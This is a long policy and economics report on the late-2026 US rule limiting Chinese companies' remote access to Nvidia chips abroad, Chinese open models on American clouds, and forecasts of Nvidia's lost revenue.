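The rule applies to Tencent's plan to rent 6,000 GB300 chips from Nscale in Indonesia. Tencent has its headquarters in Shenzhen, so it is a Chinese tenant wherever it signs the lease. Renting through a Singapore subsidiary, as ByteDance did in Norway, makes no difference, because a tenant's status depends on its ultimate parent. The chips have a combined TPP of at least 216 million, 18 times the limit.

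The deal therefore needs a licence under section 744.24, the part of the rule on computing power for Chinese companies. It also needs one because Indonesia is among the five countries for which exporters now need a licence. Changing one term at a time gives different answers:

| Version of the deal | Licence because of the tenant | Licence because of the country |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent rents 6,000 chips from Nscale in Indonesia | Yes | Yes |
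| Oracle is the landlord | Yes | No, if the exporter files reports |
| Tencent rents 150 chips and the site has no other Chinese tenant | No | Yes |
| ByteDance rents the chips, only to recommend videos | No | Yes |
| The site is in Norway | Yes | No |
| The site is in Texas | Apparently not | No |

A few days before publication, The Information described a version of the rule that covered seven countries. 황 lists Norway and South Africa among them, but the final rule left both out.

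When a licence is needed depends on where the chips are and whether Tencent is already using them. If the chips have not left the supplier, the supplier needs the licences before shipping. If Nscale already has them in Indonesia for other customers, it needs a licence to start using them for Tencent. If it was already serving Tencent above the limit on November 19, it has until February 17, 2027 to get one. The separate protection for chips in transit ends on December 21, 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of the firm's research.

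To apply the rule, Nscale has to know several things about its own business:

- **Ownership.** It needs to find out where the tenant's ultimate parent has its headquarters. If the tenant resells the capacity, Nscale also needs to know who uses it.
- **Total computing power.** It has to add up what it provides to Chinese companies at the site and at any linked site.
- **Use.** If it relies on the exemption for recommender systems, it has to know that the tenant does not also train language models on the chips.
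- **Later changes.** A European tenant that a Chinese company buys would presumably become a Chinese tenant.

The supplier needs the same information, because the licence requirement depends on what it knows when it makes the sale. A server maker such as Dell therefore has reason to ask a data centre for its tenant list. Morrison Foerster notes that the control also covers related software and technology, so an operator that BIS refuses could lose access to those as well as to new chips.

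#### After the rule

Suppliers reacted before any licence decisions. The Korean newspaper Chosun Biz reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Nanos and colleagues write that Dell and Supermicro have reportedly told customers there that they cannot deliver servers already on order. Some operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks have suspended loans for such projects.

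SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The Oracle lease could be worth about $13 billion, so the total probably excludes it or counts only part of it.

A person in Shanghai who once managed a Malaysian data-centre project told Mustaffa that up to half of Southeast Asia's signed future capacity "may not happen". He said operators reserve large amounts of electricity early to fix the price, with half of the capacity set aside for Chinese customers. Malaysia's investment minister says the country's 117 data centres have a combined maximum demand of 23.5 gigawatts. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts China's whole fleet at just over 24 gigawatts and that of the rest of Asia and the Pacific at 15, so most of the Malaysian total must be future capacity.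 Some of what the rule has stopped might never have been built anyway.

Reuters reported on November 12, citing three unnamed people, that some Chinese companies had contacted data centres abroad to reserve more capacity before Washington changed the rules (Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026)). DeepSeek and Moonshot now have more money than computing power to spend it on, according to Leong's summary of the interview with Yang.

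Chinese companies could still rent chips in the United States. Nanos and colleagues point out that these companies may legally build data centres there and use them from abroad. The Information reported in 2024 that ByteDance was renting Nvidia chips from Oracle in the United States. The November rule could therefore move some Chinese customers from Malaysian providers to American ones. The Remote Access Security Act would let the government require licences for remote access, which could close this route too. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026, but the Senate has not.

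SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to move training back to China and run inference abroad. This is plausible because the limit on computing power leaves room for inference but not for frontier training.

### Chinese models on American clouds

Microsoft added DeepSeek's R1 to Azure's model catalogue on January 29, 2025, nine days after its release. By the end of that year, Amazon and Google also offered DeepSeek and Qwen models. The customers are outside mainland China. The models run on computers that the cloud company controls, so customers' data does not go to the Chinese developer.

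The developer usually receives no money from these sales. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence and Alibaba released its Qwen3 models under the Apache 2.0 licence, and both licences allow anyone to sell access without paying the developer. Moonshot requires very large products that use Kimi K2 to display the model's name, but does not require them to pay.

Suppose a company generates a billion tokens a day with DeepSeek V4 at 87 cents per million, or $870 a day. The seller receives all of that money, whether it is DeepSeek or Microsoft charging the same price. When a cloud company sells a closed model such as Claude, Anthropic takes a share of each sale under its contract with the cloud company.

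Selling tokens can also earn a cloud company more than renting out the chips. In DeepSeek's comparison of December 1, the competing card, probably a B200, earned about $45 an hour at DeepSeek's prices, while Tencent seems to pay about $3 an hour to rent a Blackwell chip. A cloud company selling tokens from a Chinese model keeps the margin, but it is unlikely to earn 15 times the rental price, because DeepSeek's figure depends on keeping the cards busy and on a caching system that DeepSeek has not published.

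American cloud companies do not report what they earn from Chinese models, but OpenRouter's figures allow a rough estimate. Its customers used 34 trillion tokens of Chinese models in the week of August 3 to 9, 2026. At a generous $1 per million tokens, that would come to $1.8 billion a year, some of which would go to Chinese developers. Companies and governments spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). OpenRouter covers only part of the market, but even several times $1.8 billion would be a small addition to American cloud revenue.

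The chips in a cloud affect which models it can sell cheaply. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, said on a podcast that DeepSeek designed its mixture-of-experts models around Nvidia's Hopper chips and that they run poorly on Google's TPUs. He said the same of open models from Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent, and argued that these designs protect Nvidia more than CUDA does. *SemiAnalysis创始人：推理或超越石油成全球最大市场* ("SemiAnalysis founder: inference could overtake oil as the world's largest market"), by 龙, reports his remarks but gives no test results. If he is right, Chinese open models hurt Google's chip business and help Nvidia's, the reverse of what Jensen Huang fears. DeepSeek's recent work on Ascend chips may weaken that effect, but American clouds do not offer them.

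Alibaba is competing for the same foreign customers. It plans to open its first cloud regions in Turkey, Finland and the Netherlands within a year, and wants more than 20 gigawatts of data centres worldwide by 2032. Citigroup estimates that this capacity could support about $160 billion a year in cloud revenue from outside customers, according to the state-run Global Times (Ma, 2026, *Chinese cloud providers race to meet surging global AI demand*). AWS had revenue of $128.7 billion in 2025.

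Qwen helps Alibaba find customers abroad, but a Dutch company, for example, can run the same weights on AWS instead. Alibaba also needs an American licence to put controlled chips in its own data centres in Finland or the Netherlands, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial. Its foreign regions will have to rely on Chinese chips, weaker American chips or capacity rented from other companies, while AWS can install Blackwell chips nearby.

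### Whether open weights cost American clouds the Chinese market

Open weights could hurt an American cloud in China if it had been the only place to get a good model. Once anyone can download Qwen, the clouds of Alibaba, Baidu and the state-owned telecom companies can all offer it, and customers choose among them based on price, data rules and support.

But Amazon and Microsoft had little of that advantage to lose, because OpenAI blocked access to its API from China in July 2024 and Anthropic barred companies with majority Chinese ownership in September 2025. Microsoft was a partial exception, since some business customers in China could use OpenAI's models through Azure regions abroad. A good Chinese model on a local cloud makes that arrangement less attractive, and this is probably the clearest case of an American cloud company losing business in China to open weights.

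American clouds could not offer better hardware either. Their data centres in China need the same licences for Nvidia's best chips as Alibaba's do.

Chinese clouds would also have had good models if developers had not released open weights. Everlyn and colleagues report that Doubao, ByteDance's closed model, has 345 million monthly users. ByteDance's Volcano Engine ranks third in AI cloud services, and Baidu, which ranks second, kept its main models closed until 2025. If Alibaba and DeepSeek had done the same, customers in China would most likely have paid for Chinese closed models on Chinese clouds.

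AI services also made up only 5% to 6% of China's cloud spending in 2025, too little to explain the American companies' position. AWS and Azure lost out in the other 94% or so for reasons unrelated to AI models.

AI's share will grow. Frost & Sullivan puts China's use of AI models at more than 140 trillion tokens a day in 2026, over a thousand times as much as two years earlier. Many of the customers AWS and Azure still have in China are foreign companies that use the same cloud at home. Some may move to Alibaba for its AI services and take the rest of their computing with them. Open weights make that less likely, because these companies can run Qwen in AWS's Beijing region. If Qwen were closed, they would have to go to Alibaba for it.

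## Economic studies: whether the location of model development changes chip sales

Economists have measured how much American export controls cost the companies that supplied restricted Chinese firms, but not whether American chipmakers would sell more if Qwen had been developed in California instead of Hangzhou. Nobody can observe that alternative, so the best available evidence comes from times and places where one possible cause of the lost sales changed while the others stayed much the same. Most of these cases suggest that the lost sales resulted from decisions by the American and Chinese governments.

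### How a model's origin could affect chip sales

A buyer who moves a model to another make of chip pays once to adapt the software and then pays a running cost for every token. Moving from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's saves money if:

Huawei's cost per token + (cost of adapting ÷ number of tokens) < Nvidia's cost per token

Suppose a buyer would save 5 cents per million tokens by running a model on Ascend chips, but adapting the model would cost $2 million. The buyer would have to process 40 trillion tokens to break even, more than all the Chinese models on OpenRouter handled in a week of August 2026. If DeepSeek published code that cut the cost of adapting the model to $100,000, the buyer would break even at 2 trillion.

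Open models could help Huawei because once one laboratory adapts a model to run on Huawei's Ascend chips, everyone who downloads it benefits, including companies too small to have done the work themselves. If enough of them then use Ascend, Huawei gets the kind of feedback loop that helped to build Nvidia's CUDA.

Even if adapting a model to another chip is cheap, a buyer will switch only if running the model on that chip also costs less. That may well be the case in mainland China, where Blackwell servers sell at a large premium. A Norwegian company that can order a B200 at the normal price has little reason to switch, regardless of who made its model.

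The developer's location affects chip sales only if it changes how much tuning for Ascend gets done. Huawei's engineers could adapt an American open model too, but they would get little help from its developer. Chinese laboratories have reasons to help, and DeepSeek's Ascend libraries are the clearest example. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, say open weights benefit Beijing partly by giving domestic chipmakers a model to optimise for. They also describe China's support for open weights as a response to its shortage of computing power, which leading Chinese founders say has left the country about two years behind. That shortage would drive buyers to Huawei even without open weights.

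Open models could also raise sales of American chips. Most AI chips outside China are American, so a popular Chinese model gives the companies that own those chips another product to sell. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, warns that American data centres help Chinese models spread. He presents this as a problem for American AI developers, but it means more demand for Nvidia.

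A third possibility is that efficient models reduce the need for chips of any make. Luong notes that open models are lowering the computing power needed for useful deployment. If a new model halves the computing needed per token, total demand for chips falls unless people use at least twice as many tokens. Nvidia's shares dropped 17% on January 27, 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1, because investors feared such a fall. The company lost almost $600 billion in market value that day. The shares had recovered by the summer, and Nvidia's revenue rose from $44.1 billion in the quarter ending in April to $57.0 billion in the quarter ending in October.

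That day comes closest to a market test of how a Chinese open model affects an American chipmaker. But investors were mainly reacting to how little computing R1 seemed to need, so an equally efficient model from California would probably have frightened them too.

### What economists have measured

The most detailed study of what export controls cost American suppliers is *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024, revised February 2025), from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. It identified all 732 Chinese organisations on the Entity List and two related BIS lists, then searched a commercial database of business relationships for their American suppliers. It found matches for 92 of the organisations.

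The study compared each affected supplier with American companies of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China but had no listed customer. The comparison ran from three years before a listing to three years after. Suppose affected suppliers ended four Chinese relationships per year before the listing and eight per year after it, while the comparison companies went from four to five. Terminations doubled in the first group and rose 25% in the second, so the estimated effect is 2 ÷ 1.25 = 1.6, or a 60% increase.

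| Outcome for affected American suppliers | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Relationships ended with Chinese customers not on the lists | Relationships to late 2023 | 50% to 75% more |
| New relationships with Chinese customers | Relationships to late 2023 | 60% to 68% fewer |
| New customers at home or in allied countries | Relationships to late 2023 | No significant rise within three years |
| Share price after a customer's listing | 156 suppliers, 250 events, 2010–2022 | 2.5% abnormal fall |
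| Revenue, profitability and employment | 655 companies, 126 of them affected, 2007–2022 | Fell compared with similar companies |
| Capital investment | Same 655 companies | No significant fall |

The average affected supplier lost $857 million in market value as its share price fell, and all affected suppliers together lost $130 billion. Suppliers also dropped Chinese customers that were not on any list, probably because they feared these customers would pass the goods on to a listed company.

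For the yearly comparisons, Crosignani and colleagues left out 17 of the 156 suppliers because their share prices moved more on a later customer listing than on the first. This tends to select cases in which a listing mattered. They report that including all cases gives similar but noisier results.

The estimates apply poorly to Nvidia. The suppliers in the study could not replace their lost Chinese customers, but Nvidia has had more orders from the rest of the world than it could fill, and its revenue more than doubled while its licensed sales in China shrank. The study also covers listings of particular customers, mostly in telecommunications, transport and electronics. The performance limits on AI chips began in October 2022, at the very end of its share-price data.

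After a listing, the Chinese companies formed new relationships with Chinese suppliers. They also bought more from foreign suppliers that American rules did not reach, such as the Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print circuits on chips. The Netherlands restricted ASML's sales only several years later, after American pressure. Chinese companies were therefore replacing American suppliers before Alibaba or DeepSeek had released any open model, so the popularity of Chinese models isn't necessary to explain why they do the same with AI chips.

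In *Navigating Geoeconomic Risk*, Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli found that mutual funds holding affected suppliers responded by selling shares in exporters to China. Some of the $130 billion may therefore reflect nervous selling rather than lost business.

Fukao, Hayakawa and colleagues matched controlled products to detailed American trade codes and compared exports to China with exports to other countries from 2017 to 2021. They found no evidence of the effect they expected. Both sets of results can be right, because a listing can end one company's relationship while other Chinese buyers keep total exports of the product up. A trade code can also mix controlled and uncontrolled goods, which would hide an effect.

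CEPA, a think tank in Washington, describes a study which found that American controls on goods with both civilian and military uses between 2007 and 2019 caused Chinese technology manufacturers to produce more high-quality innovations. Controls may thus have helped create the competitors that now take Nvidia's sales. Crosignani and colleagues, however, cite a theoretical model by Liu and others in which comprehensive restrictions on semiconductors could make the United States better off, even after counting the damage to American companies.

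None of these studies includes a model's country of origin as a variable. A study of its effect would need buyers who can choose between Nvidia and Huawei, and a change in the available models unrelated to export rules. The dates on which laboratories add Ascend support might provide such a change. In September 2025, DeepSeek's models began to run on Ascend at launch, and other developers' models gained support at other times. An economist could compare chip orders from data centres running newly supported models with orders from those running unsupported models, much as Crosignani and colleagues compared suppliers before and after a listing.

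Results from inside China would be hard to interpret because demand for AI chips there still exceeds supply, as Rui Ma of the research firm Tech Buzz China told the Associated Press in the ABC News report. If Huawei can sell every chip it makes, better software for its Ascend chips may lengthen the waiting list without increasing sales. It may not reduce Nvidia's sales either, since Nvidia's chips are also scarce. Outside China, Huawei has sold so few AI chips that there may not yet be enough orders to study.

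### Comparisons from the record

Chinese laboratories took the lead in open models while training on Nvidia's chips. Their share of language-model downloads nearly doubled in the year to March 2026, and traces in published weights show that most of the leading laboratories used Nvidia hardware. Chinese buyers also bought the H20 heavily in early 2025, just after R1 came out, which gives no sign that success with open models was leading them away from American chips.

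Buyers may have been stockpiling that quarter because they expected a ban, which would make demand look stronger than it was. The models also had little time to affect chip sales. DeepSeek published its main Ascend libraries in September 2026, three months after the period in which IDC put Nvidia's share at 34%. The libraries cannot have caused that decline, though they could contribute to a later one.

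The H200 offers a cleaner comparison because Washington relaxed its rules while Beijing did not. Chinese companies ordered the chips, so good models that run on Ascend had not ended demand for Nvidia's hardware. Beijing then held most of the chips in Hong Kong, which suggests that its policy was the immediate cause of the lost sales.

The strongest argument that Chinese models reduce Nvidia's sales is that they could influence Beijing's import policy. Officials can hold back H200s without much disruption only if companies have other chips to use, and they reportedly prefer Chinese processors for inference, where Ascend works well. On this account, DeepSeek's and Huawei's engineers made the import limits less disruptive, and so perhaps stricter or longer-lasting.

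The timing only partly supports this explanation. Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that Chinese regulators were discouraging companies from buying the H20. That was four months before Huawei began to adapt DeepSeek's models for its own cloud, and a year before any DeepSeek model ran on Ascend at launch. Good Ascend software therefore better explains why the restrictions lasted than why they began.

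Beijing's import limits do not apply outside China, and Washington barely restricted rentals there until November 2026. Chinese companies rented large numbers of Nvidia chips abroad. McGuire's *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026), written for the Council on Foreign Relations, describes the case of Megaspeed, the Singapore company now under criminal investigation. At the end of 2023, Megaspeed had no customers and $5.7 million in cash. Then Alibaba committed to become its main customer, lenders provided billions of dollars, and Megaspeed spent billions on AI chips. Alibaba, which makes the world's most downloaded open models, thus helped to finance a very large order for Nvidia's products.

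These choices suggest that Chinese developers prefer Nvidia when governments let them choose, but their options were limited. Huawei had few chips to spare for data centres abroad. BIS also warned in May 2025 that using Ascend chips could break American export rules, so a data-centre owner in Malaysia who needed American approval for anything else would have had good reason to avoid them. In addition, much of the rented capacity was for training, where Ascend is weakest.

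Megaspeed's purchases also matter for estimating Nvidia's losses in China. Nvidia is paid for a chip even if someone later diverts it to China, so some sales that appear lost were recorded in another country. McGuire writes that senators asked Huang on December 3 how many chips Megaspeed had received and got evasive answers. Until investigators find out, those estimates will include an unknown number of chips that Nvidia did sell.

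ByteDance keeps its main models closed, while Alibaba publishes most of its models. Both had American approval to buy H200s, trained models in Southeast Asia, and ordered Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500 cards. Publishing weights made no obvious difference to what they wanted to buy. The comparison is crude, since ByteDance also needs chips to recommend videos and Alibaba has its own chip unit. Both companies are Chinese, so it tests only the effect of openness, not of location.

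Nvidia's sales have reached record levels as Chinese models have spread abroad. This is consistent with the argument that free models increase hardware sales, but it is weak evidence. American cloud companies and the makers of closed models account for most of the growth, so Nvidia would have grown quickly without Qwen. These sales figures do rule out a large loss of foreign sales to Huawei so far.

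### The arguments over selling chips to China

Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang argued to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, that the United States is "best served when the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology" (Huang 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). He also said that Americans should get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country. This would allow sales of older chips to China, which Huang has long sought.

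Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published the day before the hearing, summarises the argument of Huang and his allies that tighter controls would speed up China's move to its own chips and cost the United States the chance to keep Chinese companies dependent on American computing. In *Don't Let China's Espionage Become America's Own Goal*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, Castro (2026) similarly argues that sweeping new restrictions would weaken American chipmakers and help their Chinese competitors. He prefers targeted enforcement against smugglers.

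In *Nvidia rules out Huang's return, forms export compliance panel* (Tao and Chi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, the Chinese telecoms analyst Xiang Ligang says Nvidia could face tougher competition in China even if Washington eases its rules, because developers will have adapted their software to domestic chips. This supports Huang's warning but weakens his case for reopening the market, which would recover only some of the customers if the software has already moved. Xiang also says many inference tasks do not need high-end chips, which would make the lost customers even harder to win back.

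The main weakness in Huang's argument is that it requires Beijing to permit the dependence he hopes for. EconoTimes' *Nvidia scrutiny shifts US debate toward tighter chip controls* (2026) reports the view of Martin Chorzempa, of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, that Beijing "wants to build its own AI technology." China's Made in China 2025 plan set ambitious targets for self-sufficiency in chips in 2015, seven years before the first American controls on AI chips. On this view, Washington's decisions affected when Nvidia would lose the market more than whether it would.

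Huang can reply that official targets had little effect while Nvidia could sell freely. He says Nvidia still had about 95% of the market when the controls began, because Chinese companies bought the best product they could get. The pressure to avoid the H20 that Bloomberg reported in 2024 came almost two years after the first controls. The controls gave Huawei customers it had not been able to win, along with the revenue and engineering experience they brought. That fits Crosignani and colleagues' finding that listed Chinese companies turned to domestic suppliers after American suppliers cut them off.

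Both accounts are probably right about different periods. China's government wanted domestic chips long before 2022, but the controls made its companies want them too. Beijing might now keep its limits even if Washington removed all of its own. He Hui, a semiconductor analyst at the research firm Omdia, told the Associated Press that China "now believes in its own self-sufficiency". Both accounts explain the lost sales without reference to Chinese open models.

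Supporters of controls accept that American companies will lose sales because they want to limit China's computing power and think the next few years matter most. Rhodium Group links this view to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI. If models could soon build their successors without human help, whoever got there first might gain a lasting lead, and a few years' advantage in chips would matter far more than the lost sales. Anthropic makes this argument and adds that the United States can slow its own development for safety only if controls slow China's as well. Huang and others think self-improvement will be a gradual continuation of ordinary progress, in which case delaying China for a few years would achieve much less.

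Rhodium Group tested the two policies by estimating how many times larger the computing power installed in the United States would be than the total available to Chinese companies. In the looser scenario, President Trump makes deals with Beijing and channels Chinese rentals through the big American cloud companies. In the stricter one, Washington enforces the rules on rentals and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. The American advantage in 2030 depends heavily on how fast China expands its own chip production:

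| Policy | Chinese production expands slowly | Chinese production expands quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Looser, with deals | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 17 times | 5 times |

Rhodium Group treats Chinese production as separate from American policy, whereas Huang argues that strict controls speed it up. If strict controls were the whole reason that production expanded quickly, the choice would be between the table's top-left and bottom-right figures, which are both 5. Even on Huang's assumption, then, the United States would have the same advantage in 2030 under strict enforcement as under the looser policy. Before then, its advantage would be larger under strict enforcement, at 12 times in 2027 compared with a peak of 7. The comparison leaves out lost revenue and anything after 2030, when a stronger Chinese chip industry could matter more.

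How quickly Chinese production expands depends partly on equipment. McGuire expects Congress to pass the MATCH Act by the end of 2026. The act would ban exports to China of ASML's immersion machines, the most advanced chipmaking tools that Chinese factories can still buy. He also expects Congress to use the AI Overwatch Act to write the ban on Blackwell sales into law for at least 18 months. *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* (Scissors and Wong 2026), written for the conservative American Enterprise Institute, argues that Washington cannot claim to want to win the AI race while protecting loopholes for China.

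Luong raises a problem with this case that has more to do with open models. Controls mainly restrict the chips used to train frontier models. Open models need less computing to deploy, so Chinese factories and robot makers can run them on ordinary hardware and collect data that American laboratories do not have. Controls on training chips would do little to stop that.

Several participants in the debate have money at stake. Nvidia would gain from selling more chips in China, and it agreed in September to buy Hugging Face, so Huang has a commercial reason to defend open models too. Fortune (2025) reported that he met Trump and Republican senators on the Banking Committee on December 3, 2025, a year before his testimony, while technology companies were lobbying for limited chip sales to China. BIS relaxed its H200 policy six weeks later. At the 2026 hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused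 Huang of raising Nvidia's profits by putting national security at risk (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Anthropic sells closed models that compete with cheaper Chinese ones, so controls that slow Chinese laboratories would help its business. Huawei gains from any American or Chinese policy that keeps Nvidia out of China.

*Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* (Daniels and Dohmen, 2026), written for RAND, recommends that Washington support American open models, encourage permissive licences and recalibrate export controls, so that China gains less influence by spreading its technology. More American open models could well win back users abroad. But they would do little for Nvidia's sales in China while officials there keep its chips in storage, and elsewhere Nvidia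 already sells the hardware that runs the Chinese models.

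## Forecasts: how much chip and cloud revenue could move

The November rule on remote access could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, the investment bank Jefferies estimated that month. Nvidia expects its total revenue to grow by 75% over roughly the same period. Both forecasts could be right if other customers buy the chips that Chinese companies can no longer use.

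### Huang's $50 billion market

Jensen Huang told investors in August 2025 that China would be worth about $50 billion to Nvidia that year if the company could sell competitive products there, and that he expected the figure to grow by about 50% a year. In practice, competitive products means Blackwell chips. VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's November 2025 earnings call also gives about $50 billion a year.

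IDC's count of about 4.0 million accelerators shipped in China in 2025 gives a rough check on the $50 billion figure. Customers would have had to pay an average of $12,500 per card to spend that much. The H20 typically sold for about $12,000, and Huawei earned about $9,200 per card if its $7.5 billion of AI chip revenue came from the 812,000 cards that IDC counted. Many other cards were cheaper. Actual spending was therefore probably well below $50 billion, and Huang was describing sales that Nvidia might make without restrictions.

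At his growth rate, the market would reach $75 billion in 2026 and $112 billion in 2027. The market has not grown in units. IDC counted about 2.0 million cards in the first half of 2026, and a similar second half would bring the year to about 4 million again. Supply was short and Beijing was holding back imports, so buyers may have wanted many more.

Jefferies was more cautious about the long run. Soon after Washington stopped H20 sales in April 2025, the firm's analysts forecast that Chinese spending on AI hardware would reach 1 trillion yuan (about $145 billion) by the end of the decade, according to iTiger's *China's AI Industry Is Booming*. At Huang's growth rate, Nvidia's opportunity alone would pass that total in 2028. The analysts expected the H20 ban to cause only short-term disruption, citing the data-centre company VNET, which said China had stockpiled enough chips to last until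 at least the first half of 2026.

### What the Jefferies range covers

Data-centre revenue is what customers pay Nvidia for chips, servers and networking equipment. The $44 billion to $62 billion therefore excludes the rent that Oracle or Nscale collects from Chinese customers. Any licensed sales lost inside China would be additional, since the rule concerns computing power outside the country.

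Nvidia's sales to AI clouds, industrial companies and other enterprises came to $47.5 billion in the autumn quarter, according to secwatch.observer, or $190 billion a year at that rate. The Jefferies range is between a quarter and a third of that.

The range is also large compared with the known deals. If a Blackwell chip and its share of the server cost $40,000, the range equals lost Nvidia sales of 1.1 million to 1.55 million chips, or 2.5 million to 3.5 million H100-equivalents. The Institute for Progress estimated that Chinese companies could have remote access to about 1 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, after several years of building. The five rental contracts described earlier cover only about 126,000 chips.

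Demand may be growing fast enough to explain the difference. The range is easier to reach if it includes chips for data centres in Malaysia or Indonesia that serve customers of several nationalities, because the rule's country licences can delay those shipments too. Either way, the range is best read as an estimate of the sales exposed to the rule.

Jefferies has overestimated Chinese sales before. In July 2025, when Washington was about to license the H20 again, it said Chinese demand could reach 1.8 million units, more than Nvidia's stock of 600,000 to 900,000 (Ahmed, 2025, *NVIDIA's (NVDA) AI Chips in High Demand Despite Export Limits*). At $12,000 each, those units would have been worth about $21.6 billion, but Nvidia sold about $50 million of H20s in the quarter to October. The bank had assumed that a truce in the trade talks would let Nvidia meet reasonable demand, but Beijing discouraged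 purchases. The demand may well have existed, but Jefferies misjudged what governments would allow.

### Why a lost Chinese sale may cost Nvidia little

Nvidia cannot currently make enough chips to meet demand, so if it stops selling to a Chinese company, it can usually sell the same chip elsewhere or use the factory capacity for a newer one. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, made this argument in 2023, when Washington was considering tighter limits. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia: Stronger Restrictions Against China Could Hurt American Companies*, she cited "the strength of demand for our products worldwide" as the reason not to expect immediate harm, but warned that the American industry would permanently lose opportunities in China over the long term.

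Before the October 2023 export controls, China and other affected countries provided 20% to 25% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. In the first full quarter after the controls, China's share fell to a mid-single-digit percentage, but total data-centre revenue rose from $14.5 billion to $18.4 billion because growth elsewhere more than made up for the lost Chinese sales.

Kress, who was interim chief executive until the board reinstated Huang, was similarly confident after the November 2026 rule. On December 1 she said the company's growth plans were "completely still intact" and reaffirmed the 75% forecast for the next financial year (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CFO Colette Kress says growth plans 'completely still intact'*).

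That forecast allows a comparison of the Jefferies range with Nvidia's overall revenue. Nvidia's revenue for the four quarters to January 2027 should total about $424 billion if the company meets its $130 billion forecast for the last quarter. Growth of 75% would bring the next year's revenue to about $741 billion. Losing the $44 billion to $62 billion in the Jefferies range, with no replacement customers, would reduce growth to between 60% and 65%. If other buyers took 90% of the chips, the loss would be $4 billion to $6 billion, less than 1% of that year's revenue. If Jefferies already allowed for such replacement sales, the demand at risk would be larger than its range.

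Chipmakers can redirect a product to other buyers only if those buyers want it. Nvidia designed the H20 for China to comply with American export limits. Few buyers elsewhere had a reason to choose it over faster chips, so Nvidia had to take a charge for unsold H20s after the April 2025 ban. The H200 is a standard product and much easier to sell elsewhere.

### When other buyers stop filling the gap

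How easily Nvidia can replace a Chinese customer depends on what is in short supply. In August 2026, Huang said that shortages of memory and other components had kept Nvidia's first growth forecast for the next financial year to 70% (Vance, 2026, *Nvidia projects $673 billion in sales as AI demand widens*). When memory is short, every chip that a Chinese tenant does not get helps fill another customer's order.

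An electricity shortage has a different effect from a chip shortage. VectorShift lists power and financing, along with memory and foundry capacity, among the constraints that Nvidia discussed in November 2025. A server meant for a data centre in Johor can go to Texas, but the building and its power supply cannot. If customers in Texas are waiting for electricity rather than chips, they have nowhere to install the server. American policy could make redirecting servers harder. *Nvidia's next CEO must lead a supervised international business* (Hong, 2026) reports that President Trump said on November 20 that he wanted to stop American companies from building data centres abroad.

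Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, secwatch.observer reports. At the gross margin of 71% to 72% that Nvidia forecasts for the winter, next year's planned sales of $741 billion would cost about $211 billion to produce, so the commitments would cover nearly two years of production at that level. They allow Nvidia to grow while parts are scarce, but leave it with more to sell if demand disappoints. If sales fell 10% short of the plan, or $74 billion, Nvidia would badly want the Chinese customers it could not serve.

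Nvidia forecasts revenue of $130 billion for the quarter to January 2027, 12% more than in the previous quarter. Because the quarter has an extra week, revenue per week would grow by only about 4%. This does not show that demand is running out, since Nvidia beat its previous forecast by $7.8 billion. Weekly growth that stayed near 4% while supply was expanding would be an early sign that demand is running out.

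Vance reports that Nvidia is financing some of the data centres that buy its chips. Buyers who depend on this financing are less reliable replacements for Alibaba or Tencent, which can pay from their own profits.

### Three cases for the coming year

A simple formula gives the amount that Nvidia gains from having Chinese customers:

Net gain = licensed sales in China + offshore sales that survive the rule − sales redirected elsewhere

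Redirected sales are the amount other buyers would have paid for the same chips. If every chip had another buyer at the same price, the net gain would be zero, no matter how much Chinese companies bought.

The table assumes $53 billion of offshore demand, the midpoint of the Jefferies range. It also assumes that 20% of this demand remains if Washington enforces the rule well, and 70% if enforcement is weak. Under good enforcement, the remaining demand comes from operators that get licences or stay under the computing threshold, and from Chinese companies that rent chips in the United States instead. Both percentages are illustrative, since BIS has barely begun to apply the rule. Licensed sales, when they resume, run at the autumn 2026 rate of $2.4 billion a quarter. Amounts in the table are in billions of dollars a year.

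| Case | Licensed sales | Surviving offshore sales | Net gain if 90% redirected | Net gain if 50% redirected | Net gain if none redirected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt continues | 0 | 10.6 | 1.1 | 5.3 | 10.6 |
| Licensed sales resume | 9.6 | 10.6 | 2.0 | 10.1 | 20.2 |
| Offshore rule weakly enforced, halt continues | 0 | 37.1 | 3.7 | 18.6 | 37.1 |

For example, if licensed sales resume and half the chips would otherwise have been sold to other buyers, the net gain is $10.1 billion (9.6 + 10.6 − 10.1).

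The net gain depends most on the share of chips that other customers would take. In the weak-enforcement case, reducing that share from 90% to zero adds $33 billion. Enforcement changes the net gain by up to $26.5 billion, but by only $2.7 billion when 90% of the chips have other buyers. Licensed sales change it by at most $9.6 billion. Even the largest figure in the table is 5% of the $741 billion that Nvidia would earn if it met its growth forecast.

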